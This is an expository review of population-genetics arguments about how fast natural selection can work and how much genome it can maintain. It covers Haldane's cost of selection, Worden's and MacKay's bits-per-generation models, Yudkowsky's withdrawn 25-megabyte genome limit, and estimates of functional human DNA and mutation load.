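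Walter ReMine, who has used Haldane's limit to argue for creationism, objected in the same discussion that no allele can go from few copies to many without a reproductive excess. He was right for a population of constant size, but he was discussing how fast a population can change, while Felsenstein was discussing whether it survives. Another participant, Donal Hickey, returned to Haldane's comparison with cattle. British farmers had replaced their Shorthorn herds with Friesians in very few years by inseminating all their cows with Friesian semen, although a cow usually has only one calf a year. A bull can have far more calves than a cow, so a limit based on the number of calves per cow can be much too strict when breeders select the males.

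Nunney tested Felsenstein's case with computer simulations. His populations had up to about 5,000 members, and their fecundity rose when their numbers fell. The environment changed steadily, so each population had to keep replacing its alleles at one to seven loci. Nunney looked for the shortest interval between substitutions at which none of 20 simulated populations went extinct.

The answer depended mainly on how often beneficial mutations appeared. If one appeared at least once every two generations, populations could adapt substantially faster than Haldane had estimated. If they were rarer, the necessary interval rose steeply. At a mutation rate of five in a million, a population would need at least 50,000 members to produce one every two generations. Large changes in the maximum number of offspring had relatively little effect. Selecting several traits at once also had a lower cost than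 Haldane's theory predicts, because part of the cost did not increase with the number of loci.

### Measuring the 10 per cent

Haldane had adopted the 10 per cent figure on thin evidence, but it survived all of these arguments. Ewens and Nei used it, as did Felsenstein, who expressed it as k = 1.1. Matheson and colleagues later applied their method to a 2007 model of asexual populations by Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher, and found that when populations are large and beneficial mutations are common, adaptation at the predicted speed often requires more than 10 per cent of deaths to be selective. A real cap of 10 per cent would therefore slow adaptation in such populations.

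To find out what the share can be, Matheson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small annual weed. The experimenters had grown 517 inbred lines from across Europe at two sites, Madrid and Tübingen, Germany, with high or low watering. In each pot they either sowed 30 seeds or sowed about ten and kept one seedling at random. The two sites, two watering levels and two sowing methods made eight environments, and most lines had five to seven pots in each.

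Matheson and colleagues treated the best line's death rate in each environment as unavoidable for every line. They counted deaths above that rate as selective and divided them by the number of plants at the start, since every plant of an annual species dies within the year. They also estimated the reproductive excess, in spare seeds per pot.

| Environment | Selective share of deaths | Spare seeds per pot |
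|---|---|---|
| Madrid, low water, 30 seeds | 96% | 260–360 |
| Tübingen, low water, 30 seeds | 63% | 830–1,400 |
| Madrid, high water, 30 seeds | 56% | 20,000–21,200 |
| Tübingen, high water, 30 seeds | 37% | 10,400–11,800 |
| Madrid, low water, one seedling | 66% | 970–1,270 |
| Tübingen, low water, one seedling | 56% | 1,680–2,080 |
| Tübingen, high water, one seedling | 11% | 8,850–9,650 |
| Madrid, high water, one seedling | 8.5% | 15,900–16,700 |

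The ranges for spare seeds come from assuming that 1 to 10 per cent of seeds would land on suitable ground, a percentage the experiment did not measure. The lines produced similar numbers of seeds, so the analysis covers only differences in survival.

Six of the eight shares are far above Haldane's 10 per cent, and the other two are close to it, though the abstract of the 2025 paper describes all eight as much higher. In the driest, most crowded pots, selective deaths were 96 per cent, which corresponds to k = 25. If selection that severe could continue every generation, Nei and Felsenstein's formula would allow a sweep about every three generations. The lowest share, 8.5 per cent, would allow one about every 104 generations.

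The results from single seedlings are less reliable than those from the pots with 30 seeds. In six environments at least one line had no deaths, so the method counted every death in the other lines as selective. But with only one plant in each pot, a line could easily have no deaths by luck. In the dry Tübingen pots, 44 per cent of single seedlings survived. If every line had had that chance of survival, a line with six pots would have kept all six plants about once in 146 tries, and three or four of the 517 lines would have had no deaths. Matheson and colleagues corrected for the chance that the best line was just lucky, but their correction is zero whenever that line has no deaths. The crowded pots held far more plants of each line, so their shares of 37 to 96 per cent are stronger evidence.

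Lines from all over Europe differ more than neighbouring plants do, which could exaggerate the selective share. Matheson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for every possible pair of lines. Genetic distance explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the share, so closely related pairs did not give consistently lower figures. But even the most similar lines may differ more than typical members of one natural population. A single season also cannot show how long such severe selection could last, since it would quickly eliminate the worst lines and leave fewer differences for selection to act on.

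The number of spare seeds does not directly determine the speed limit either, because the limit also depends on how crowding regulates the population. When an adult tree dies, for example, fewer seeds fall, but saplings can grow in the gap it leaves. A selective death at one stage of life can therefore improve survival at another. Matheson and colleagues conclude that no general formula for the limit exists when selection acts at more than one stage. The thale cress data cannot show how crowding affects the limit, because each pot contained only one line, so different lines never competed for the same space.

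Matheson and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and caution that the conditions were not natural. The plants were watered throughout, and in most environments the best line lost hardly any plants. In the wild, accidents would probably kill many more plants of every line, which would lower the selective share and use up some of the spare seeds. They call for measurements under more natural conditions, and in species that produce fewer offspring, before anyone concludes that the selective share is typically high.

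## 1995 to 2003: one bit per generation, or thousands?

Haldane had counted sweeps, but Worden, in his original paper of 1995, estimated how quickly a species can gain design information, meaning information that shows in its bodies and behaviour. He put the limit at a few bits per generation. MacKay (2002) concluded that a sexual species with a large genome could gain thousands of bits per generation, repeating the result of his 1999 preprint in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Maynard Smith refereed Worden's paper, and a talk he gave prompted MacKay's.

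### Information that shows

Worden's measure, genetic information in the phenotype (GIP), depends on how tightly the members of a species cluster in each visible trait. If half of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while every member of another species has blue eyes, the second species has one more bit of GIP. Halving the spread of a continuous trait also adds one bit, so a species whose weights average 50 kg with a standard deviation of 5 kg has one more bit than a species with the same average and a standard deviation of 10 kg.

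A complex organ such as the brain varies in many ways, and its GIP is the sum over all of them. Biologists can't measure a species' total GIP, because they may always find new traits, but they can measure how GIP changes between two generations for any fixed list of traits. GIP measures how uniform traits are, not how good they are. If the average weight rose from 50 kg to 60 kg and the spread stayed the same, the species' GIP would not rise.

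Worden's limit on the long-term gain in GIP is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair. All traits share this total, so with four offspring per pair, the immune system, the skeleton and the brain can together gain at most one bit per generation. Actual gains can be far smaller. In Worden's eye-colour example, the blue-eyed share of the population took about 25 generations to reach 99 per cent, a gain of 0.92 bits, or 0.04 bits per generation.

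Without sex or mutation, if half the young die in each generation, no type of genome can more than double its share of the population. A doubling is one bit, so the limit is one bit per generation. Most of the 1995 paper argued that the limit still holds with sexual reproduction and in finite or uneven populations, though Worden concedes that this part was not rigorous. He also allows short-term exceptions. For example, a mole might lose its eyes through one genetic switch but keep the genes for building them, and its descendants could then recover the whole organ in a few generations.

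Yudkowsky brought Worden's paper into the debate on artificial intelligence by using it for the first step of his 2007 argument, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong.

### MacKay's model without sex

MacKay's model uses truncation selection, as Maynard Smith's 1968 reply to Kimura did. Each of N organisms has one copy of a genome with G sites, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good sites. In each generation, the N organisms produce 2N young and die, and the fitter half of the young survive.

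In the asexual version, each parent has two children, which differ from it only by mutation. Suppose mutation flips an average of u sites per genome, from good to bad or from bad to good. More flips make the children more varied, which gives selection more to work on. But once most sites are good, most flips do harm. If f is the fraction of sites that are good, MacKay's approximate result for the number of good sites gained per generation is

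gain = √u − 2u(f − ½).

The first term is the benefit of selecting among varied children, and the second is the damage from mutation. The gain is greatest when u = 1/(16(f − ½)²), where it equals 1/(8(f − ½)). When three quarters of the sites are good, the best mutation rate is one flip per genome, and the population gains half a site per generation. When nearly all the sites are good, the best rate is one flip per four genomes, and the gain is a quarter of a site per generation.

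MacKay counts each site gained as roughly two bits. A random genome is already half right, so putting the other half right, G/2 sites, completes G bits. An asexual population therefore gains between about half a bit and one bit per generation for most of its history, which agrees with Worden. (It can go faster for a short time at the start, when a random flip is as likely to help as to harm.)

### What recombination adds

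In the sexual version, the survivors pair off at random and each couple has four children. At each site, a child is equally likely to inherit either parent's allele.

- **Spread.** If half the alleles at each site are good, each site adds ¼ to the variance in the number of good sites. Over G sites the variance is G/4, and the standard deviation is ½√G.
- **Selection.** The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The survivors therefore have 0.8 × ½√G, or 0.4√G, more good sites than the average newborn.
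- **Mating.** Two parents with 512 good sites out of 1,000 have different sets of them, so one child may inherit 525 and another 500. On average the children have 512, the same as their parents. Mating renews the spread without lowering the mean, whereas mutation lowers the mean whenever it creates spread.

The next generation can repeat the gain. With 1,000 sites, selection corrects about 13 per generation. With 100 million, the standard deviation is 5,000 and selection corrects about 4,000 per generation.

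One round of mating does not restore all of the spread that selection removes. MacKay's fuller calculation allows for this, and also for the loss of variation as good alleles become common:

gain = 0.62 √(f(1 − f)G).

At f = ½ this is 0.31√G, or about 3,100 sites per generation when G is 100 million. MacKay checked the theory with a simulation of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 sites each, and the results matched it closely. By the formula, such a population takes about 80 generations to go from half its sites being good to all of them. He estimated that a population relying on mutation alone would take between 1,000 and 2,000 generations.

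The result does not require a sharp threshold between survivors and the rest. If individuals compete in random pairs and the fitter of each pair survives, progress is slower by a factor of only √2.

### Apes, humans and the conditions for speed

MacKay applied his model to the difference between apes and humans. He assumed 4 million years of separation and 10 years per generation, which gives 400,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have supplied 400,000 bits. But human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 1.6 per cent of sites, and a full description of those differences takes about 700 million bits. At √G bits per generation, where G is the number of sites, selection could have supplied 40 million bits if G is 10,000 and 4 billion if G is 100 million.

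The DNA comparison is weak evidence for the faster rate. MacKay himself noted that some of the differences could be neutral, and if Kimura was right about drift, most of them are.

The faster rate also requires a large population. With 100 million sites, one generation of selection raises the frequency of each good allele from 50 per cent to only 50.004 per cent. This is equivalent to a selection coefficient of 0.00016, which drift overwhelms in a population of a few thousand. In MacKay's simulations, the theory fitted poorly once the population fell below about √G, where G is the number of sites, because some bad alleles reached fixation by luck. He cites a 1995 analysis by Baum and colleagues in which a population needs about √G(log G)² members to make such accidents unlikely, or several million for 100 million sites. Worden puts the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens* at about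 10,000, so the model at its fastest fits our ancestors poorly.

MacKay's model also mixes genes more thoroughly than real animals do. In two of his variants, neighbouring sites tended to stay together, with an average of one crossover (a switch from one parent's DNA to the other's) every 20 sites. Large populations evolved about as quickly as before, but populations had to be larger to avoid fixing bad alleles. A human egg or sperm has only a few dozen crossovers in three billion bases, so blocks of many millions of bases pass down together.

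Real populations also don't vary at every site. Two copies of the human genome differ at about one base in a thousand, or about 100,000 of 100 million sites. The standard deviation would then be about 220 good sites instead of 5,000. The fitter half would be ahead by about 180 sites instead of 4,000, even if every difference affected fitness equally. Mutation would also have to keep supplying new variation as selection used up the old. Worden similarly objects that good alleles take many generations to appear.

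### How both figures can be right

The following calculation of relative information accounts for most of the gap between Worden's and MacKay's figures, though neither Worden's 2022 postscript nor MacKay's chapter contains it.

In the first generation, each good allele's frequency rises from ½ to ½ + d, where d = 0.4/√G. For a small shift, the relative information at one site is 2d²/ln 2 bits. Over G independent sites the total is

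G × 2(0.4/√G)² / ln 2 = 0.32/0.693 = 0.46 bits.

Because G cancels out, the 0.46 bits found earlier for 1,000 sites applies to a genome of any size. With 100 million sites, the first generation gains 4,000 good sites instead of 13, but the relative information is still 0.46 bits, which is within Worden's limit of one bit.

The shifts then add up from one generation to the next. While the frequencies are still near one half, each site has moved about t × d after t generations. Relative information grows as the square of the shift, so the total is about 0.46t² bits. For 1,000 sites with perfectly free mixing, the figures are:

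| Generation | Good sites per genome | Relative information so far (bits) | Added in that generation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 525 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 625 | 46 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 742 | 177 | 17 |

The gain passes one bit in the second generation, which adds 1.07 bits even with MacKay's incomplete mixing. When every site is good, the total is 1,000 bits.

With sexual reproduction, a cull worth one bit per generation can add 17 bits because each genome combines parts from many ancestors that survived a cull. An asexual genome has only one ancestor per generation, so after 20 generations it has been through 20 bits of selection. A sexual animal has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, but the number of distinct ancestors in any generation cannot exceed the population size. This is why a later general bound depends on population size. MacKay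 had already noted that choosing which of 2N young survive takes at most 2N bits, so a small population cannot gain √G bits per generation.

MacKay instead attributed the disagreement to competition. In his model, survival depends on an animal's rank among its competitors, whereas in Worden's, an animal's genotype fixes its chance of having children, whatever its competitors are like. Worden called this difference "a red herring", but the 1971 limit of Nei and Felsenstein, which also assumes fixed chances of survival, shows that it matters a great deal. With two offspring per adult, the limit is one bit per generation, and taking an allele from 50 per cent to fixation uses one bit. A thousand such sites would therefore take about 1,000 generations even with free recombination, compared with 80 in MacKay's model. Thousands of bits per generation require both recombination and competition.

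Whether Worden's limit holds in this model also depends on the choice of traits. If each of the 1,000 sites controlled its own visible trait, such as eye colour in Worden's example, the GIP gained would equal the relative information in the table. It would reach 177 bits after 20 generations, but Worden's limit allows only 20. If the only visible trait were the total number of good sites, the limit would hold easily. The population could then gain no more than about 6 bits of GIP in its entire evolution, because the starting spread of 16 sites either way represents only 6 bits of variety.

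### Worden's 40-bit trait

Worden published his reply to MacKay in 2022, six years after MacKay's death. He was wrong to object that MacKay never defined genetic information, because MacKay's chapter uses Kimura's measure.

Worden also gave the example of a fish evolving a detector of electric fields that requires 40 bits of new GIP and improves fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of one fish having all 40 bits right is about one in a trillion, so the organ must evolve in stages, for instance ten stages of 4 bits, each improving fitness by 2 per cent. About one fish in 16 has the first 4 bits right by chance. With a 2 per cent advantage, this type takes about 130 generations to make up half the population, and the next stage can then begin. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed up the spread of each stage.

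The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only one trait, whose stages must evolve in sequence. A hundred such traits evolving at once would gain 3 bits per generation, and the dispute is over whether they can. In MacKay's model, sex lets selection spread many alleles at once, though it doesn't make any single allele spread faster.

Worden adds, wrongly, that in MacKay's model the 40-bit trait could easily have evolved in one generation. The 4,000 sites put right are the average animal's net gain across 100 million sites, and at each site the good allele has become only slightly more common. For any 40 particular sites, one generation of selection raises the chance that an animal has all 40 good alleles by about 0.3 per cent of its former value. By MacKay's formula, perfecting all 100 million sites takes about 25,000 generations.

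### Is fitness additive?

Worden mainly objects that fitness is nothing like a sum. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is at least a product of many terms, and it is zero if any term is zero. An eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together.

Multiplicative fitness is less of a problem than Worden suggests. If each good allele multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding a fixed amount, the animals would still rank in the same order, so the fitter half would be the same individuals. Worden also thinks it absurd that huge numbers of different genomes should have exactly equal fitness, as they do when fitness is a count of good sites. Giving the sites unequal weights would remove these ties, and the √G result would still hold as long as a few sites didn't dominate.

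The model's result is weakened when an allele helps in one genome and harms in another. MacKay tested this by scoring sites in pairs, with a pair counting as good only if its two alleles differed. Early on, the sexual population did worse than the asexual one because mating split up good pairs. It became fitter only later, because it was better at removing harmful mutations. A population with additive fitness improved faster than one with paired sites. Worden's postscript is therefore wrong to state that MacKay's fast increase was unchanged in every version of the model.

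Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, extended the model to such pairs, counting a pair as good if its alleles match. Their equations show how free mixing can undo the progress made by selection. Suppose selection has made 80 per cent of pairs good, half of them with two 0s and half with two 1s. Both alleles still have a frequency of 50 per cent, so free mixing brings the share of good pairs straight back to 50 per cent. Selection can make lasting progress only after one allele has become more common than the other.

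MacKay expected interactions to be weak in practice. Sex gives the greatest advantage to species with additive fitness, so he thought evolution might favour genomes organised that way. He also suggested that errors in making proteins could smooth out sharp interactions. A cell whose gene is one mutation away from coding for a working enzyme would sometimes make the enzyme by mistake, so being close would already benefit the cell.

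### What twins, spruces and sugarcane indicate

Geneticists can measure how much of a trait's genetic variance is additive, how much is due to dominance and how much is due to epistasis. MacKay's result depends on the additive part, because parents pass on alleles but mating breaks up combinations of them.

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive variance is typically over half of genetic variance and often close to all of it. Some of their evidence came from Australian twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so if genetic effects were purely additive, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between fraternal twins. Across 86 traits, the correlation averaged 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Interactions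 would raise the ratio above two and a shared upbringing would lower it, so the two effects could cancel, but Hill and colleagues think an exact cancellation is unlikely.

Fitness may suit MacKay's model less well than height or blood pressure does. In laboratory animals, the additive share of *all* variation, including environmental variation, averaged 0.46 for bodily form and 0.26 for life-history traits such as fertility. The response to selection is proportional to the square root of that share, so at 0.26 the gain is about half of what the model gives.

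Genes can still interact when most of the genetic variance is additive. Hill and colleagues considered two genes whose effect depends on whether their alleles match. If one allele of each gene has a frequency of 10 per cent, 88 per cent of the genetic variance is additive, because nearly everybody has the common allele of the other gene, so the rare allele has much the same effect in most bodies. At 40 per cent the additive share is only 14 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is zero. The essay *Beneath the surface of the sum* similarly reports that most of the heritable variation in simulated traits looked additive even when every variant worked only through interactions with others. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) states the same caution in its title.

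This limits how far the twin data support MacKay's model. The model starts with every allele at 50 per cent, where interactions have their greatest effect. In natural populations most alleles are rare or nearly fixed, so their effects look additive at present. As selection moved thousands of them through intermediate frequencies, the effects of some would change or even reverse. The data are therefore better evidence for a fast response over a modest number of generations than for fast progress all the way to the optimum.

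Some traits are far from additive. In white spruce, *Implementation of the Realized Genomic Relationship Matrix to Open-Pollinated White Spruce Family Testing* attributes 11 per cent of the total variance in height and 52 per cent of the total variance in wood density to interactions between genes. *Improved genomic prediction of clonal performance in sugarcane by exploiting non-additive genetic effects* attributes up to 58 per cent of the genetic variance in sugarcane yield to interactions and about 30 per cent to additive effects. Dominance also accounts for more of the variance in some animals than the human figures suggest. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* found that it made up about a quarter of the genetic variance in pigs, rats and mice, though this average excludes traits in which dominance was negligible.

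Large human databases have begun to reveal interactions too. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* detected some contribution from them in all 25 traits it analysed. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* (2026) tested 53 traits for single variants whose effect depends on the rest of the genome, and found 16 cases in 12 traits. Its lead author, Boyang Fu, said in *Computational Method can Detect How Genes Interact to Influence Complex Human Traits* (AZoLifeSciences, 2025) that researchers had previously lacked the tools to detect such interactions at scale.

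Worden's claim that additive models are irrelevant to any living species is too strong, because additive effects make up most of the usable variation in many traits. MacKay's figure of thousands of bits per generation is too high for a species like ours, mainly because the population is small, DNA passes down in large blocks and most sites hardly vary.

### The new parts of the human brain

Worden was mainly interested in what the limit implies about human intelligence. Animals with brains have lived through roughly 100 million generations. If selection added a tenth of a bit per generation to brain design, the total would be about 10 million bits. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last 2 million years, less than 1 per cent of that period, so he concluded that at most a few per cent of its design is new. On this view, humans have more brain circuits than other primates, but almost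 all of them are of the same kinds.

The conclusion depends on the limit holding for traits that many genes affect, but competition and recombination can let selection exceed it for those traits. A general limit of one bit per generation therefore does not prove that selection added only a little to the human brain, though that may still be true.

Worden also used the limit against a theory of language by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues, in which the ability to build nested sentences appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. He calculated that if this ability took 24 bits of new design, the chance of its arising in one of about 8,000 people was 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or one in 2,048. He then wrote that one can safely dismiss any theory that needs an event with a probability below one in a billion, but one in 2,048 is far above that threshold. If each generation had the same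 independent chance, such an event would happen about five times in 10,000 generations, or roughly 200,000 years.

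## 2007: the claim that a mammal's genome can hold at most 25 megabytes

Worden and MacKay disagreed about how fast a species can gain information. A species also has to keep the information it already has, because every generation copies its DNA with errors, and most of the errors that matter are harmful. Selection has to remove these errors, and only the remaining selection can add new information. In November 2007, Yudkowsky used this argument to calculate that a mammal's useful genome can be at most 25 megabytes, but a simulation he wrote to check the argument contradicted it.

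### One mutation, one death

Haldane had studied the cost of upkeep in *The Effect of Variation on Fitness* (1937), twenty years before his paper on the cost of selection. Suppose that mutation turns a fraction u of the good copies of a gene into a harmful allele in each generation, and that the allele lowers its carriers' chance of survival by s. In a single-copy population where a small fraction q carry the allele, selection removes about sq per generation. The frequency settles where removal matches arrival:

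sq = u, so q = u/s.

The population loses a fraction sq of its members to the allele, and this equals u because s cancels out, as it does in the cost of a sweep. A lethal mutation kills its first carrier. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 people before one of them dies of it. In both cases, one new mutation on average causes one death or prevents one birth.

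In animals with two copies of each gene, the rule still holds if one copy of the allele does half the harm of two. If the allele is fully recessive, each death removes two copies, so there is one death for every two mutations. LessWrong's summary of the debate concludes from the rule that if spectacles make short sight less dangerous, short sight will become more common until it causes as many deaths as before.

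The rule also means that a base of slight importance takes as many deaths to maintain as a vital one. The total number of deaths depends only on U, the number of new harmful mutations per individual. If the mutations act independently, average fitness is e⁻ᵁ times what it would be without them, and geneticists call the shortfall the mutation load. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* calculates that, with U at 2.2 in humans, harmful mutations would kill 89 per cent of all offspring, and each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population constant. Maintaining the genome takes U/ln 2, or 1.44U, bits of selection per generation, by the same conversion that Kimura used for sweeps.

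According to LessWrong's summary, the evolutionary biologist George Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that most species had long ago accumulated as much information as selection could maintain. He saw no reason to think mammals were more complex than dinosaurs. Yudkowsky called it a truism among biologists that most selection maintains existing information.

### From one bit to 25 megabytes

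*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* put a number on this ceiling in four steps:

1. Selection supplies a mammalian gene pool with at most about 1 bit per generation, which is Worden's limit for four offspring per pair.
2. Copying errors change about one base in 100 million per generation.
3. Every meaningful base needs the same amount of selection to protect it, so 1 bit can protect roughly 100 million bases, in which about one error arises each time the genome is copied.
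4. Each base holds 2 bits, so 100 million bases hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

The human genome has 3 billion bases, so about 97 per cent of it would have to be junk. Yudkowsky thought that evolution had probably reached the limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and had since been replacing old complexity with new. He took it as confirmation that the Human Genome Project had found only about 25,000 protein-coding genes. These would fit into 100 million bases with plenty of room for the DNA that regulates them.

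The third step is loose. If harmful mutations kill independently, 1 bit of selection can offset only 0.69 new ones per individual. Each person also has two copies of the genome, so selection can protect about 35 million bases, or 9 megabytes. This stricter limit is about a third of Yudkowsky's figure, which he offered only as a rough one. *The Case for Junk DNA* reaches a limit close to the stricter one by similar reasoning. If people acquire 70 to 150 new mutations each and can tolerate about one harmful one, only about 1 per cent of the genome, or 30 million bases, can be essential.

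### The simulation that disagreed

Yudkowsky's program simulated a sexual population much like MacKay's. When each good site had a 10 per cent chance of going bad each generation, he expected selection to maintain 10 good sites, but it maintained about 20.

The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation to run faster and gave it 1,000 individuals with 1,000 sites each. He varied the mutation rate per site, m, from 3 to 14 per cent. The number of good sites was proportional to 1/m², not 1/m as Yudkowsky had argued, so halving the mutation rate quadrupled the number. At a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent, the population kept about 947 of its 1,000 sites good, while the limit by Yudkowsky's argument was 200.

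Another reader changed the program to make the organisms reproduce asexually. At error rates of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, the population then kept 6, 12 to 13, and 27 good sites. If one death removes one mutation, the population can keep at most the number of sites that half of the offspring inherit without any error, which is 6.6, 13.5 and 27.4 for those rates. The old rule is therefore nearly exact for asexual organisms, but sexual reproduction makes it fail.

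Sex lets selection remove more harmful mutations because it distributes them unevenly among offspring. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the standard deviation of that number is about √N. With an average of 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, and the better half of the population carries about 80 fewer than average. If the worse half die without reproducing, that can therefore offset up to about 80 new mutations per individual. Under the old rule, offsetting that many would require e⁸⁰ offspring per adult.

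LessWrong's summary explains that one death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation still causes one death. Maynard Smith had made the same argument about sweeps in 1968.

Wei Dai pointed out that MacKay's equations predict the result. With G sites, of which a fraction f are good, mutation spoils mfG sites per generation. Selection restores 0.62√(f(1 − f)G), by MacKay's formula for the gain under free mating. The two balance when

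f = 1/(1 + 2.6m²G).

The formula gives 939 good sites for Wei Dai's run with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, close to the 947 he found. It also explains why Yudkowsky found that lengthening the genome did not raise the number of sites maintained in the way he thought MacKay's theory required. When the genome is long and the error rate high, the number of good sites levels off at about 0.38/m².

For an error rate m of one in 100 million, 0.38/m² is about 4 × 10¹⁵ bases, over a million times the length of the human genome. No real species could maintain so many. The simulation ranks individuals without error by their number of harmful mutations, and every mutation does equal harm. In real populations, many deaths are due to chance, and many mutations are so mild that they can spread to the whole population by genetic drift. The simulation refutes the derivation of 25 megabytes, but because of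 these simplifications it does not show that all 3 billion human bases could be meaningful.

### Information and error correction

Aaronson had objected to the argument before anyone ran a simulation, saying that it confused two senses of information. He compared the genome to a program in which many bits arise at random, many others follow mechanically from earlier bits, and the programmer can choose only K bits. Far more than K bits of the finished code may do something useful. Genomes also grow by copying and reversing stretches of themselves. In *Deoxyribononapproximability*, Aaronson turned this into a problem for computer scientists by asking how hard it is to estimate the fewest insertions, deletions, reversals and copyings that could have produced a given DNA sequence.

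Yudkowsky accepted that when a gene is duplicated and one copy then mutates, the genome can gain a second complex protein faster than a count of the separate bases would suggest. But he thought the limit on meaningful bases still held, because every base in the new gene can be miscopied, whatever its origin.

Aaronson agreed and said that he had misread the argument, which concerned how many bases selection can protect at once. He illustrated it with a string of bits that should all be 0. At each step, someone sets one chosen bit to 0, and then two random bits flip. However long this continues, only three quarters of the bits can be kept right, compared with the half that would be right by chance. When errors occur faster than repairs, a large part of the string is effectively random.

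Aaronson then found a loophole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a computer of any size can work reliably even if a small fraction of its bits go wrong at every step, as long as it stores information redundantly and keeps correcting it. A genome with such a code could protect any number of bases, even at the present error rate. Aaronson conceded that this was probably irrelevant to real biology. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had never produced such a code, and added that it would stop useful mutations as well as harmful ones. Aaronson replied by imagining a cell that corrects all its new mutations except one, chosen at random.

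Keeping spare copies of a gene is less effective. A reader suggested that if an animal had four copies and needed only one, each death would remove four mutations. Yudkowsky answered that four copies also acquire four times as many mutations.

### What he withdrew and what he kept

After the simulations, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, which he had added to the older arguments. He advised readers to cite only George Williams and the Genome Project. He still believed that species gain about one bit of information per generation, because this seemed to fit the time that evolution had taken. He also still doubted that dogs are more complex than dinosaurs, and could not see why a genome with 3 billion meaningful bases would contain so few genes.

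The number of genes is weak evidence of how much DNA is useful. One reader gave the example of collagen, a protein in skin, tendons and ligaments. A single gene can specify the protein, but the body also needs instructions for where and when to make it. Yudkowsky's belief in a slow rate of gain may be right for mammals, but there was no longer a general proof of it.

### How much human DNA matters

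Biologists can estimate how much of the genome is useful without any theory of load. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammalian genomes and looked for sequence in which selection had resisted the insertion and deletion of bases. The 8.2 per cent is about 250 million bases, or 62 megabytes at 2 bits per base. This is about two and a half times Yudkowsky's maximum of 25 megabytes, and only about an eighth of the constrained sequence can be protein-coding.

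The comparison damages Yudkowsky's claim less than it seems to, because many changes to useful DNA are harmless. About 40 per cent of mutations in protein-coding regions do harm, according to Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. If the same share applied throughout the 250 million bases, they would have as many harmful mutations as 100 million bases in which every change did harm, which is the number Yudkowsky allowed.

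More recently, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mutations are harmful in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*. Selection keeps harmful alleles rare, so they compared how common genetic variants are in DNA that might be functional and in nearby DNA that shows little biochemical activity. This let them separate the effects of selection from those of population history. They concluded that 7 to 9 per cent of mutations in non-coding DNA are harmful. That is equivalent to over 200 million bases in which every change is harmful, at least twice Yudkowsky's limit.

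However, most of these mutations are very mild, with about four fifths having selection coefficients between 0.00001 and 0.001. In a population of 10,000, Ns is between 0.1 and 10, so drift strongly influences many of them, and selection maintains those bases only loosely. Di and colleagues also report that older comparisons between species put the harmful share of all mutations at 5 to 6 per cent, while a recent study of 240 placental mammals put it as high as 10.7 per cent. Comparisons between distant species can miss DNA that became useful only recently, and Rands and colleagues found that useful non-coding sequence changes quickly as species diverge.

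### Graur's hundred children

In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to map biochemical activity in human DNA, assigned a function to 80 per cent of the genome, far more than any of these figures. Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston, used mutation load to argue that this was impossible. He calculated how many children each couple would need to keep the population constant if 80 per cent of the genome were functional. They would need 102 at the lowest rate of harmful mutation he considered, with all but two dying or failing to reproduce, and more than the number of stars in the visible universe at the highest.

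Graur assumed that a human population could sustain at most four children per couple, and concluded that at most 15 per cent of the genome can be functional. (The abstract of *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives the limit as 25 per cent.) The 15 per cent figure also assumes that only 4 per cent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. With his own best estimate of 40 per cent, each couple would need 24 children even if only 5 per cent of the genome were functional. Graur wrote that if more than a fifth of the mutations in functional DNA were harmful, the limit would fall below 2 per cent, "which is clearly false", and he inferred that the harmful share must be very small.

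It is at least as reasonable to infer that the load formula exaggerates the deaths. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) argued this in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, applying to mutation load the objection that Ewens had made to Haldane's ideal animal in 1970. If 5 per cent of the genome is functional, and a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.5 per cent in one copy and 1 per cent in two, the average person carries 320 harmful mutations. The chance that someone carries none is e⁻³²⁰, and even the fittest of a billion people would carry about 230.

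The table gives the fitness of that person, and of an imaginary person without harmful mutations, as multiples of the average.

| Functional share of the genome | Fittest of a billion people | Person with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 24 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 7.4 | 79 trillion |

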